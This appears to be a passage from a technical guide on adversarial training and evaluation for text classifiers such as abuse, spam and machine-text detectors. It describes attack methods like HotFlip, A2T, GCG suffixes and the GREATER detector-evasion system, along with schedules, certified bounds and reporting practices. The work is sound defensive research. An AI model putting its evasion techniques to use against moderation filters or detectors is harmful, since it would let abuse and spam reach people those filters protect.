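The attack is designed to save time and memory. It ranks the words by gradient. It looks up each word's 20 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings once and stores them as candidate replacements. It checks similarity with a version of DistilBERT that needs less than a tenth of the memory of the Universal Sentence Encoder, which uses up to 9 gigabytes. It changes at most 10% of the words, and during training it stops after 200 queries per text.

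In Yoo and Qi's timings, A2T took about 6 seconds per IMDb review and TextFooler about 17. At those speeds, 4,000 attacks before each epoch would take nearly 7 hours with A2T and 19 hours with TextFooler. Attacking all 20,000 reviews in their IMDb training set would take 33 hours per epoch with A2T and four days with TextFooler. These are only rough estimates of training time, because the timings come from attacks on a finished classifier, and failed attacks take time without producing an example.

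Attacking only a fifth of the data may not make the classifier much less robust than attacking all of it. When Yoo and Qi varied the share of the IMDb set they attacked from none to all, 20% gave the most robust classifier, although the exact share made little difference.

The examples in this schedule are never more than an epoch out of date, but with a large training set the classifier may change a great deal within an epoch. The schedule makes it practical to use an attack with proper constraints. It also lets the developer inspect a random sample of the attack's output before each epoch, which is impossible when the examples are generated and discarded within a mini-batch.

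### A growing pool

The schedules so far discard old examples or never renew them. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, keep the old ones and add to them. They adapted language models with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters into classifiers for spam, film reviews and other texts. Their main attack was GCG, which adds ten tokens to the end of a message and leaves the rest alone, but the schedule would work equally well with synonym swaps or character edits. Each round goes as follows:

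1. Attack 200 clean training texts, using the current classifier, and add the results to the pool.
2. Draw 1,000 texts, some from the pool and the rest from 20,000 clean ones. At most 800 may come from the pool.
3. Train on the 1,000 texts and save a copy of the classifier.

| Round | Examples in the pool | Drawn from the pool | Drawn from clean text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| 2 | 400 | 400 | 600 |
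| 3 | 600 | 600 | 400 |
| 4 | 800 | 800 | 200 |
| 8 | 1,600 | 800 | 200 |

After the fourth round, the pool holds more examples than the classifier can use, so the program ranks them by loss and by age and averages the two ranks. It favours recent examples that still cause a high loss. An example about 140 places lower than another in the combined ranking is half as likely to be drawn.

The attack also gets stronger, from 8 search steps at the start of training to 64 at the end. Howe and colleagues found that an attack of fixed strength rarely succeeded in the later rounds, so the model would have had little more to learn from it.

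Keeping a pool of examples for reuse makes sense when each one takes a lot of computation to generate. At 64 steps with 128 candidates per step, GCG may check 8,192 versions of a single message, or 1.6 million for a round of 200. Reuse also keeps old attacks in the training data while the classifier learns to resist new ones. With only 200 texts per round, people can check the labels by hand.

| Schedule | Classifier that the examples target | Adversarial examples per clean text |
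|---|---|---|
| One batch | The original | Depends on the batch |
| Every mini-batch (HotFlip) | The current one | 1 |
| Every epoch (A2T) | At most one epoch old | 0.2 |
| Growing pool (Howe and colleagues) | The current one for 200, earlier ones for the rest | 0.25, rising to 4 |

No published experiment compares all four schedules using the same attack and the same amount of computing, so the choice depends mostly on how much computing each example takes. Character flips take little enough to be generated for every mini-batch. A synonym attack with a similarity check suits the epoch schedule, and the pool is the natural choice for a large classifier or a slow attack. A single batch is a reasonable first step, particularly if people will check every text, but a developer who stops there is assuming that attackers won't search for new examples that fool the retrained classifier.

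### Noise on the embeddings

A cheaper approach doesn't edit the text at all. It moves the words' embeddings slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and trains on the result. If $\epsilon$ is the furthest that any entry may move, the best step by the gradient's estimate is:

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_{e} L(\theta, x, y)\bigr)$$

If an embedding has three entries with slopes of 0.4, −0.2 and 0.1, and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the step is (0.01, −0.01, 0.01), which raises the estimated loss by 0.007. Computing the step requires one extra backward pass and no synonyms, constraints or search.

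The direction of the noise matters. Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, point out that a random vector in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so on average it hardly changes the loss. With 768 dimensions, a common size for language models, random noise typically has less than 4% of the effect of noise of the same length aimed along the gradient, and it lowers the loss as often as it raises it.

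Embedding noise produces vectors that don't match any real word, but an attacker has to send real words. Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted embedding noise to their character-level classifier and found that it gave much less protection than training on actual flips. Wang and colleagues left such methods out of their comparison because these methods are usually meant to improve accuracy on clean text.

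A small change to one embedding vector also can't reproduce a typo that splits a subword token into three. Cohen and colleagues therefore offer a separate variant that lists possible character edits and uses the gradient to choose the worst one. They treat embedding noise and character edits as different choices for the set $S(x)$ in the training objective and don't combine them, so a developer who expects both synonyms and typos would have to decide how to mix them.

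Cohen and colleagues designed their method for small datasets and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adjusts only a small part of a large model. With fewer than 1,000 clean training examples, some models fine-tuned this way lost more than half of their accuracy on test messages with swapped words. The method is meant to help with everyday noise such as typos and unfamiliar phrasing, which is easier to handle than edits a spammer has tested against the filter.

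### Choosing swaps that make rare word pairs

Gradients aren't the only way to find swaps that a classifier handles badly. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, counted how often the word sequences in adversarial examples occur in the training set. An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ consecutive words, and a text's n-gram frequency is the average count over all its n-grams:

$$\Phi_n(x) = \frac{1}{N-n+1} \sum_{i=1}^{N-n+1} \phi(g_i)$$

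Here $N$ is the number of words in the text and $\phi(g_i)$ is the number of times the n-gram starting at word $i$ occurs in the training set. Across six attacks, three kinds of classifier and two datasets, 93.5% of adversarial examples had a lower word-pair frequency than the original texts. The pattern was slightly weaker for single words. Replacing "impressed" with "stunning" in "will be impressed by" introduces a more common word, but creates the pairs "be stunning" and "stunning by", neither of which occurs in the training set.

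Lu and colleagues then trained classifiers on swaps that make word pairs rarer. They built on an existing method that represents each word during training as a weighted blend of its synonyms' embeddings. The existing method uses the gradient to set weights that raise the loss, whereas their version gives more weight to the synonyms that form the rarest pairs with neighbouring words. On IMDb reviews, average accuracy under three attacks was 69.3% with word-pair frequencies and 68.2% with gradients, compared with 10.7% for classifiers without adversarial training. On news items, the gradient version did slightly better, with 86.1% against 85.5%.

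Plain counting does surprisingly well, which suggests that much of what classifiers learn from adversarial training is how to handle unusual combinations of words. However, the test favoured the defence because the attacks had to use the same synonym sets. An attacker who knew about the method could look for swaps that form common word pairs. About 6% of the adversarial examples already kept or raised the frequency of their word pairs.

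### Training the attacker too

In all of these recipes, the attack follows fixed rules. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes GREATER, a system that instead trains an attacker alongside the classifier. The classifier detects machine-written text, and the attacker edits such text until it passes as human-written.

The attacker contains a small network that scores how important each token is to the detector's decision. It slightly alters the embeddings of the most important tokens, uses a language model to find the real tokens that best fit the altered embeddings, and swaps them in one by one until the detector gives the wrong answer. Then it undoes every unnecessary swap. The attacker has access only to the detector's outputs, so it takes its gradients from a second, openly available model.

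In each training step, the program first freezes the detector and adjusts the attacker's scoring network, partly to match the second model's gradients and partly to make the detector choose the wrong label. The updated attacker then edits the texts, and the detector trains on the originals and the edited versions with equal weight, which is the same combined loss as before with $\alpha = 1$. The examples should get harder gradually, because the attacker starts weak and improves along with the detector. Howe and colleagues get a similar effect by adding search steps on a fixed schedule, which is much simpler.

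Li and colleagues list the computation needed to train the two networks as a limitation. Someone who runs a small filter would probably do better to use that computation for a stronger fixed attack.

### Training for a provable bound

Adversarial training can only use the edits that its attack finds. Certified training tries to cover every allowed edit by calculating a limit on how far any of them can move the classifier's score. One established method, interval bound propagation, draws a box around the embeddings of a word and all its synonyms, then calculates the range of scores that inputs from such boxes could produce. The boxes also contain many vectors that belong to no word, so the range is wider than necessary and training has to guard against inputs that no attacker could create. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training with this method cut a recurrent network's accuracy on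 unedited Yahoo! Answers questions from 75.1% to 51.2%.

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, limit the network's slopes and its curvature instead. Suppose that $M_j$ is the steepest that the score $F$ can be in entry $j$ of the input, and $T_{jk}$ is the largest possible curvature for entries $j$ and $k$. If an edit moves the entries by $\delta_j$, the change in the score obeys:

$$\lvert F(x') - F(x) \rvert \;\le\; \sum_j M_j \lvert\delta_j\rvert + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{jk} \lvert\delta_j\rvert \lvert\delta_k\rvert$$

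If an input has a single entry, a slope of at most 2, a curvature of at most 4, and synonyms that move the entry by at most 0.3, the score can change by no more than 2 × 0.3 + ½ × 4 × 0.09 = 0.78. No allowed synonym can therefore bring an abusive comment that scores 1.0 above the threshold below it. Training adds up all the limits in $M$ and $T$, multiplies each total by a weight, and adds both to the ordinary loss on clean text, without running any attack. The network learns to classify correctly while keeping its slopes and curvature small.

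The first sum in the inequality is already a valid bound (0.6 in the example) because $M_j$ limits the slope at every point, so adding the curvature term can only loosen it. Penalising curvature can therefore help only by changing the network that training produces, or through a tighter calculation that uses the slope at the original text.

Bouri and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 90.7% on a Yahoo dataset, 23.4% better than they got by limiting slopes alone. This is far higher than the accuracy Wang and colleagues' networks reached on clean Yahoo! Answers questions in ten categories, so the two tests were probably quite different.

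Even a tight bound leaves out a good deal:

- It covers only the synonyms in a fixed list, which Bouri and colleagues build from each word's nearest neighbours in the embeddings. An attacker can use another dictionary.
- It says nothing about misspellings, added words or paraphrases.
- It guarantees a stable answer, which is harmful if the list contains words that change the correct label.
- It exists only for recurrent and convolutional networks, and not for models such as BERT.

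Certified training is therefore most attractive where the developer really can list the edits in advance.

### Choices that go wrong

Weak attacks during training are a common problem, because attacks fast enough to use there miss some adversarial examples. Ebrahimi and colleagues give this as the reason their beam-search attack still fooled the retrained classifier most of the time. Yoo and Qi allowed A2T 200 queries per text in training but 2,000 in testing, so their classifiers also faced a stronger attack in testing than in training. Li and colleagues measured the effect directly by varying how many queries GREATER's attacker could make during training. From the lowest setting to the highest, the success rate of a separate paraphrasing attack fell from 10.8% to 3.45%. Howe and colleagues strengthen the attack as training proceeds. This reserves the extra computation for later rounds,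 since a weak attack finds plenty of examples in the early ones.

An attack can also produce too few examples because the classifier is improving and more attempts fail. On IMDb test reviews, A2T fooled an ordinary BERT classifier 42.9% of the time, so collecting 4,000 examples at that rate would take about 9,300 attacks. A2T stops when it reaches the end of the training set, so later epochs may fall short of their quota. A developer should log how many attacks succeed in each round. If the number drops sharply, either the classifier has become robust or the attack is too weak to expose its remaining flaws, and only testing with a stronger attack can distinguish the two.

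A classifier that sees the same few hundred edited texts repeatedly can memorise them. This is hard to notice because its loss on those texts falls whether or not it has learned anything about synonyms. Yoo and Qi shuffle the training set before each epoch so that the attack doesn't keep starting with the same texts. This may also explain why they needed only 20% of the data while Wang and colleagues call for plenty of examples. Generating 4,000 new examples in each of three epochs can supply up to 12,000 different ones, compared with 4,000 from a single batch.

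Attacking only abusive comments can teach a classifier to treat signs of editing as signs of abuse, as Zhu and colleagues' toxicity classifiers seem to have done. This is an easy mistake to make because people don't disguise harmless comments, and Li and colleagues edit only machine-written texts for the same reason. Their main comparison reports only attack success rates, which don't show whether the detector has begun to mislabel awkward human writing as machine-written. HotFlip, A2T and Howe and colleagues avoid the problem by attacking texts from every class. For an abuse filter, this means also attacking harmless comments to find edits that get them wrongly flagged, then training on the edited comments with the label "harmless".

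Finally, the old threshold may no longer suit the new classifier. Recall the imaginary filter with 10,000 comments, of which 500 are abusive, and suppose that the developer trained it on a set with the same proportions. Adding 1,875 edited abusive comments raises the abusive share of the training set from 5% to 20%. A classifier trained on that mixture expects abuse more often, and its scores rise accordingly. If nothing else about it changed, the odds it gives to "abusive" would be multiplied by:

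$$\frac{0.20 / 0.80}{0.05 / 0.95} = 4.75$$

A harmless comment that used to score 0.30 would now score 0.67, and a threshold of 0.5 would flag it. The filter would also catch more abuse in both clean and edited text, and the developer might credit adversarial training with an improvement that lowering the old filter's threshold would have produced. The threshold would have to rise from 0.5 to about 0.83 just to undo this shift.

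In practice, retraining changes other things too, so the developer can't calculate the new threshold from the proportions. Instead, the developer scores harmless clean comments that weren't used in training and picks the threshold that flags the same share as before, which is 2% for the imaginary filter. The comments should be as real users wrote them, typos included, because a threshold set on tidy text will flag too many people who type badly.

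## Measuring what the classifier misses before and after retraining

The operator of a filter wants to know how much unwanted text gets through when people try to evade it. Most research papers instead report an attack success rate, which excludes texts the classifier missed before the attack, so the operator has to add those back.

### From attack success to missed messages

Take 1,000 abusive messages and an invented filter that misses 5% of them as written, which is 50 messages. An attack then edits the other 950 and gets 80% of them through, which is 760. The filter has now missed 810 of the 1,000, or 81%. If $c$ is the false negative rate on clean text and $a$ is the attack success rate, the false negative rate under attack is:

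$$\text{FNR}_{\text{attack}} = c + (1 - c)\,a$$

Here that is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.81.

The formula assumes that messages the filter missed before the attack stay missed. This is reasonable for an attacker who tries the original first, since they have no reason to edit a message that already gets through. An attacker who edits every message without checking may cause the filter to catch a few it would have missed, as happened once in Hummel and colleagues' spam test, so the formula slightly overstates the misses in that case.

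The denominator of the success rate also matters. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024) divides by the number of texts the classifier got right, as the formula requires. Dividing the 760 successes by all 1,000 messages would give 76%, and the formula would then give 77.2% instead of 81%. *FlipJev* (2026), which describes an attack that adds a suffix to a text, counts only decisions that were both correct and confident, so its rates fit the formula only if one also knows what happened to the less confident decisions.

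In papers that report accuracy, accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy times $(1 - a)$, where $a$ is the attack success rate. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) gives all three figures for each model, which is good practice because the success rate alone can mislead. In 2020, Morris and colleagues used their TextAttack library to train a small recurrent network on 3,000 film-review sentences, with and without adversarial training against TextFooler. They then attacked both versions with word swaps chosen by HotFlip.

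| | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under HotFlip | Attack success rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.30% | 64.57% | 16.5% |
| Adversarial training | 61.85% | 55.75% | 9.9% |

Adversarial training lowered the attack's success rate, but the retrained network got 44% of the sentences wrong under attack, compared with 35% for the ordinary network, because it had lost so much accuracy on clean text.

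### Saved examples and fresh attacks

Suppose the developer of the invented filter saves the 760 successful edits for testing and retrains on adversarial examples made from other messages. The retrained filter misses 228 (30%) of the saved edits. The developer also reruns the attack to find new edits that fool the retrained filter. The filter misses 60 (6%) of the 1,000 original messages, and the new attack succeeds on 564 (60%) of the other 940, for a total of 624 misses.

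| | Old filter | Retrained filter |
|---|---|---|
| Clean messages missed | 5% | 6% |
| Saved examples missed | 100% | 30% |
| Messages missed under a fresh attack | 81% | 62.4% |

The saved examples suggest that retraining solved most of the problem, while the fresh attack still gets well over half of the messages through.

The old filter misses 100% of these examples because the attack program saved an edit only if the old filter missed it. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a filter to catch injuries in stories, and they faded these bars in their chart because the rate is 100% by definition. Any other classifier will almost certainly miss fewer of the same examples, even if it is just as easy to attack.

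Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, showed how large this effect can be. They attacked a BERT classifier with TextFooler and saved the results, including the texts on which the attack had failed. Then they trained BERT twice more on the same clean data, without adversarial training, and changed only the random seed, which determines things like the order of the training examples.

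| BERT classifier | Short reviews: saved examples | Short reviews: fresh attack | IMDb: saved examples | IMDb: fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.66% | 5.66% | 3.48% | 3.48% |
| New seed, first run | 45.36% | 3.46% | 76.64% | 1.64% |
| New seed, second run | 45.80% | 2.97% | 76.23% | 2.46% |

These are accuracies, so higher is better. On IMDb, retraining with a new seed alone raised accuracy on the saved set from 3% to 76%, though the new classifiers were no harder to attack. The drop in the invented filter's miss rate from 100% to 30% could therefore have come from the seed alone. To check, the developer can retrain a control on clean text only, with a new seed, and test it on the same 760 examples. If the control misses 45% of them, only the drop from 45% to 30% can be attributed to adversarial training.

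Some published results come from testing on saved adversarial examples, and others from running a fresh attack on the retrained model. Si and colleagues call these "static" and "targeted" evaluation, and had to email some researchers to find out which one they had used. They list the original PWWS paper among those that used saved examples. *Robust Text Classification* (2023) uses "static" differently, for examples that were not generated against a particular model. The choice of test can change the conclusion. Yoo and Qi's retrained BERT, for instance, classified 94% of saved TextFooler examples correctly on IMDb, yet a fresh TextFooler attack succeeded 66% of the time.

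Saved examples are still useful for checking whether edits already in circulation will keep working, since many spammers reuse old messages and can't query the new filter. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied classifiers on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. When someone had trained a published classifier further, 71.3% of the examples that fooled the original also fooled its successor. Testing saved examples takes only one query each, so a developer can do it after every update. To find out what happens when attackers adapt to the new filter, though, the developer needs to run a fresh attack.

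### Why the true worst case may be higher

A better search might succeed on messages where this attack failed, so 62.4% is a lower bound on the share of messages someone could get past the retrained filter with the allowed edits.

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, measured how many errors HotFlip misses by trying every allowed edit. They allowed up to three typos per sentence, each replacing a character with one nearby on the keyboard. Even the short sentence "you 've seen them a million times ." had 2,951 possible versions. A character-level sentiment classifier trained with HotFlip got 74.9% of sentences right under a HotFlip attack, but it got every version right for only 25.8% of sentences.

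Trying every edit is impossible for long texts with many synonyms, but a developer can raise the lower bound by running the attack for longer. In a test by Tamber and colleagues, an attack on a retrained model succeeded 9% of the time with a small search budget and 78% with a larger one.

Running several attacks also helps, provided the developer counts a text as missed if any of the attacks gets it through. Suppose a character attack gets 300 messages past the retrained filter, including 100 that the synonym attack couldn't. An attacker who can try both gets 664 messages through, the synonym attack's 564 plus those 100. Adding the 60 clean misses brings the false negative rate to 72.4%. Averaging the two success rates would make the filter look safer than it did under the synonym attack alone.

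Invalid examples, by contrast, make the rate too high. If readers find that 10% of the 564 synonym edits are no longer abusive, only about 508 count, and the rate falls from 62.4% to 56.8%. The corrected rate is still a lower bound, because a longer search might have found valid edits for some of the messages whose edits were rejected.

### Comparing filters at the same false positive rate

Lowering a threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, so the comparison above is fair only if both filters flag the same share of harmless messages. Suppose the developer set both thresholds to flag 2% of these messages. The table also shows what might happen at 5%.

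| | Harmless messages flagged | Clean abuse missed | Attack success rate | Abuse missed under fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old filter, original threshold | 2% | 5% | 80% | 81% |
| Old filter, lower threshold | 5% | 3% | 65% | 66% |
| Retrained filter, threshold raised | 2% | 6% | 60% | 62.4% |
| Retrained filter, original threshold | 5% | 4% | 50% | 52% |

A developer who retrained the filter and left the threshold alone would report that the miss rate fell from 81% to 52%. About half of that drop does not come from adversarial training, because lowering the old filter's threshold would have cut the rate to 66%. The rise in the false alarm rate from 2% to 5% could be a problem. If there are 19 harmless messages for every abusive one, these 1,000 abusive messages arrive with 19,000 others, and the filter wrongly flags 570 more harmless messages than before.

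Very low miss rates need particularly careful interpretation. The injury filter missed only two or three of 2,447 injuries, but its thresholds were so strict that it also rejected about a quarter of the harmless text.

The developer also has to repeat the attack at each threshold. An attack that stops as soon as the filter's score drops below 0.5 will leave many messages at 0.45 or 0.48. If the developer then lowers the threshold to 0.4 and retests the same messages, the filter catches these and appears much more robust. But an attacker facing the new threshold would have made another swap or two.

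### Small samples and lucky runs

With 1,000 messages, the usual 95% margin of error for a rate $p$ is about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/1000}$. For the 62.4% this is 3 percentage points, so the improvement from 81% is far too large to be chance. The rise in clean misses from 5% to 6% may be chance. Both filters were tested on the same messages, so the comparison depends on the messages that only one of them missed. Suppose 25 messages were missed only by the old filter and 35 only by the new one. If the filters were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in four.

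The formula for the margin breaks down when there are very few misses. If a filter misses none of its test messages, the formula gives a margin of zero, which would mean the filter was certainly perfect. A better approach is to ask how high the true miss rate could be without making that result surprising. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no misses in $n$ independent messages is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives:

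$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a classifier misses none of 150 messages, its true miss rate could still be 2%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 messages without a miss. If the classifier misses two of 1,000 messages, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.7%.

These calculations assume that the messages are independent and represent the text the filter will receive. Three hundred edited versions of 30 insults give less information than 300 separate insults. If one attack fails 300 times, the 1% bound applies only to that attack with that budget.

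Results also vary by chance between training runs. Si and colleagues used PWWS to attack three copies of RoBERTa that differed only in their seeds. On the same 488 IMDb reviews, accuracy under a fresh attack was 16%, 27% and 17%. A ten-point difference between one ordinary classifier and one adversarially trained classifier could therefore come from the seeds. Yoo and Qi trained each of their models three times, which is a sensible minimum when there is enough compute.

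### How hard the attacker has to work

Retraining may also help by making attacks harder, even if most of them still succeed. The simplest measure of this is the number of edits an attack makes. When Si and colleagues attacked an ordinary RoBERTa with PWWS on IMDb, the attack replaced 37% of the words on average. Against a version trained on adversarial examples and on blends of pairs of training examples, it replaced 60%. If a spammer has to replace that many words, the advertisement may no longer get its message across.

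Averages of this kind can mislead because they usually cover only successful attacks. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), the attack's success rate fell during adversarial training, while the share of words replaced first rose and then began to fall. The paper's explanation is that the classifier first learned to resist examples with many replacements, leaving those with few. Suppose half of the successful attacks swap two words and half swap eight, for an average of five. If retraining stops every eight-swap attack, the average drops to two, and the classifier looks easier to fool even though it has improved.

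Tamber and colleagues include failed attacks in the average by counting each as 512 search steps, the most they allowed. This average is still too low, because those attacks would have needed some unknown number of steps beyond 512. The median avoids this problem as long as more than half of the attacks succeed. Better still, a developer can report the success rate at several edit limits, such as one, two, five and ten.

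For an attacker who can only see the filter's outputs, the number of queries may matter more. *FlipJev* allows 2,000 evaluations per document, and a search of that size on an email took between 1.5 and 2.6 minutes and cost about $0.10. The same paper also uses up to 5,000 evaluations to search for one suffix that works on many texts. An attacker who finds such a suffix can add it to any number of messages, so the cost per message can be close to nothing. When the attackers are people, their time is a natural measure, and Ziegler and colleagues recorded how many minutes their contractors needed for each successful example.

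Xu and colleagues measure something different: how many single words can change a classifier's answer. For each word $w$ in the vocabulary $V$, they calculate $\kappa(w)$, the share of correctly classified texts that the classifier gets wrong when $w$ replaces some word in the text. Their robustness measure is:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{w \in V} \kappa(w)$$

$\rho$ is the share of all text-and-word pairs in which the word can't change the classifier's answer at any position. Four messages and a vocabulary of five words make 20 pairs. If exactly one word can change the answer for each message, an attacker can fool the classifier on all four, so the attack success rate is 100%. But the other 16 pairs are safe, so $\rho$ is 80%.

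A classifier with a high $\rho$ can therefore still be vulnerable. Xu and colleagues retrained a BERT hate-speech classifier on texts with single-word changes. On test data, $\rho$ rose from 71.4% to 92.5%, but the success rate of their single-word attack fell only from 92.1% to 64.4%. With a vocabulary of about 30,000 words, a $\rho$ of 92.5% still leaves an average of 2,250 words per text that change the classifier's answer, and the attacker needs only one that fits.

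The measure also has to come from texts not used in training. On a sample of the training data, the same classifier's $\rho$ was 96.6%. The gap between training and test texts was wider for a film-review classifier, whose $\rho$ after the same kind of retraining was 99.8% on training texts and 83.1% on test texts.

$\rho$ has two other weaknesses. It counts every change of answer, even when the new word changes the meaning, so a classifier scores lower for correctly changing its answer when "good" becomes "bad". It is also slow to calculate exactly, which took 197 hours on a graphics card for one news classifier. Xu and colleagues therefore use gradients, much as HotFlip does, to pick out words likely to change the answer, and they stop checking after a set number of failures in a row. This shortcut misses some words that would change the answer, so it can only overestimate $\rho$. I would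 use $\rho$ to supplement the attack success rate, because it helps show whether an attacker has thousands of options or only a few.

### A checklist for reporting results

- **Test texts.** State how many unwanted and harmless texts there were and where they came from. Confirm that no version of them was in the training set.
- **Errors on clean text.** Give the false negative rate and false positive rate of both classifiers, with their thresholds set to the same false positive rate. Add the false positive rate on harmless texts that contain typos or synonym swaps.
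- **The attack.** Name the allowed edits, the constraints, the information available to the attacker, and the limits on edits and queries. Say whether the budget was larger than in training.
- **Fresh attack.** Run it against each classifier at the threshold that classifier will use. Give the counts, such as "564 of 940", along with the false negative rate under attack.
- **Saved examples.** Report them separately, beside the result for a control retrained on clean text with a new seed.
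- **Several attacks.** Give the share of texts that at least one of them got through.
- **Validity.** Give the share of successful edits that readers thought still deserved their label, and the number of edits they read.
- **Uncertainty.** Give margins of error and the range over several training runs. If there were no misses, give the upper bound of $3/n$.
- **Effort.** Show the success rate at several budgets, and count the failed attacks when reporting a typical number of edits or queries.

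## Results against the attacks used in training and similar ones

Most published experiments test a retrained classifier against the attack used in training or a similar one. This is the easiest test for a defence, yet the results range from a large improvement to none.

### HotFlip against a classifier trained on flips

Ebrahimi and colleagues trained four versions of their character-level news classifier and attacked each with HotFlip, using all 7,600 test items. The first version trained only on clean text. The other three also trained on noisy character embeddings, random character changes, or flips chosen by HotFlip. The last column of this table is clean accuracy multiplied by the share of attacks that failed.

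| Training | Errors on clean text | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 8.27% | 98.16% | 1.7% |
| With embedding noise | 8.03% | 87.43% | 11.6% |
| With random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% | 4.0% |
| With HotFlip's flips | 7.65% | 69.32% | 28.3% |

Training on HotFlip's character flips reduced the attack's success by 29 points, nearly three times as much as training with embedding noise did. Training on random character changes reduced it by less than three points, so exposure to misspellings in general gave little protection against those chosen using the gradient.

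HotFlip training also lowered the error on clean text by 0.62 points, or about 47 items. The margin of error for a rate like this is about 0.6 points, so the improvement may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the training hurt accuracy on clean text.

The attack still succeeded more than two thirds of the time, mainly because it searched more thoroughly than the attack used in training. In an invented example, a news item has three possible flips. Two are in the word "election" and are estimated to raise the loss by 0.9 and 0.8, and one is in "minister", with an estimate of 0.5. The training attack calculates the slopes once and makes the two flips with the highest estimates. But the first flip has already garbled "election", so the second adds only 0.1, for a total of 1.0. The attacker's beam search recalculates after the first flip. The flip in "minister" would now add 0.7, because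 the classifier depends more on the words that are still intact, so the search chooses it and reaches a total of 1.6. Training can therefore include millions of flips but few of the most damaging combinations.

The beam search also tracks ten partly edited versions of an item at once and succeeds if any one of them does, while each pass through the training data contains one edited version per item. The training settings may have contributed too, since a different number of flips per item might have made the classifier more robust.

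The 69.32% figure covers only flips. Insertions and deletions made up about a fifth of HotFlip's edits against the original classifier, but Ebrahimi and colleagues left them out of both the training and this test. An attacker who also used them would probably succeed more often.

### A thousand examples that made no difference

Alzantot and colleagues ran their genetic attack on reviews from the IMDb training set, added 1,000 adversarial examples to the training data, and retrained their recurrent network from scratch. The new network classified nearly all of the added examples correctly, but they saw no additional robustness on test reviews. They call this a preliminary experiment and give no success rate for the attack on the retrained network, so there may have been a small improvement.

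High accuracy on the added examples is easy to achieve. The genetic attack typically changed about 15% of the words, so each added review shared its label and most of its text with a clean review in the same training set. The network could classify the edited version correctly by recognising the unchanged text, without learning anything about the swapped words, but that wouldn't help it with a new review.

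Wrong labels probably don't explain the failure. When 20 volunteers labelled 100 of the attack's adversarial examples, 92.3% of their answers matched the original label. Alzantot and colleagues attribute the failure to the diversity of the edits their attack can make, which 1,000 examples can't cover.

The contrast with HotFlip has several possible causes. HotFlip's examples made up half of every mini-batch and targeted the current classifier, while the genetic attack's examples made up 4% of the training set and targeted the old classifier. The two attacks also make different kinds of edits. I think the small number of genetic examples is the most likely cause, because another synonym attack produced a more robust classifier on IMDb when it supplied thousands of new examples in each epoch.

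### A2T on four datasets

Yoo and Qi used that attack, A2T, to train BERT and RoBERTa on long film reviews from IMDb, one-sentence film reviews, Yelp reviews, and SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from the other. They then attacked the classifiers on 1,000 test texts from each dataset, using A2T and four attacks they hadn't used in training. This table gives the attack success rates against BERT, with ordinary training first and A2T training second.

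| Attack | IMDb | Short film reviews | Yelp | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
| Particle swarm | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

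A2T's success rate fell on every dataset, by 70% on IMDb and 71% on the sentence pairs. The other attacks' success rates fell considerably on IMDb but much less on the other datasets.

TextFooler is the most informative comparison because it takes synonyms from the same embeddings as A2T but has looser limits. It considers 50 neighbours per word instead of 20, accepts less similar sentences, and can change any number of words. After retraining, the gap between their success rates on IMDb grew from 42 points to 53. If both attacks ran on the same reviews, TextFooler succeeded and A2T failed against the retrained classifier on at least 53% of them. Much of the protection covered only the edits A2T is allowed to make.

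On short reviews, TextFooler's success fell by one point. A shortage of training examples may explain this, though the results on sentence pairs are evidence against it. For the reviews, A2T was supposed to supply 1,700 examples per epoch, or 20% of the 8,500 training reviews. Once its success rate had dropped to 13%, attacking the whole training set would have produced only about 1,100. For the sentence pairs, A2T had 550,000 pairs to attack and would have produced about 86,000 examples per epoch even at its lowest success rate, yet TextFooler still fooled the retrained classifier 92.2% of the time.

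The length of the text may matter more. A long review usually expresses its opinion in many places, so a classifier can learn to rely on several of them, and a few swaps do less damage. A one-sentence review may reveal its opinion in only one word, and many of the sentences in the pairs are shorter still. Yelp doesn't fit this explanation very well, since its reviews are usually longer than a sentence and TextFooler's success rate there rose by two points after retraining. But that rise is within the margin of error for 1,000 texts, and against RoBERTa, its success rate on Yelp fell from 74.5% to 68.7%.

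Yoo and Qi report that adversarial training lowered the success rate of the four outside attacks in all but five of 64 comparisons, which cover two kinds of adversarial training and both models. A2T training lowered the rate in 30 of its 32 comparisons, but by less than three points in nine of those 30. Counting improvements therefore makes the transfer look more uniform than it was.

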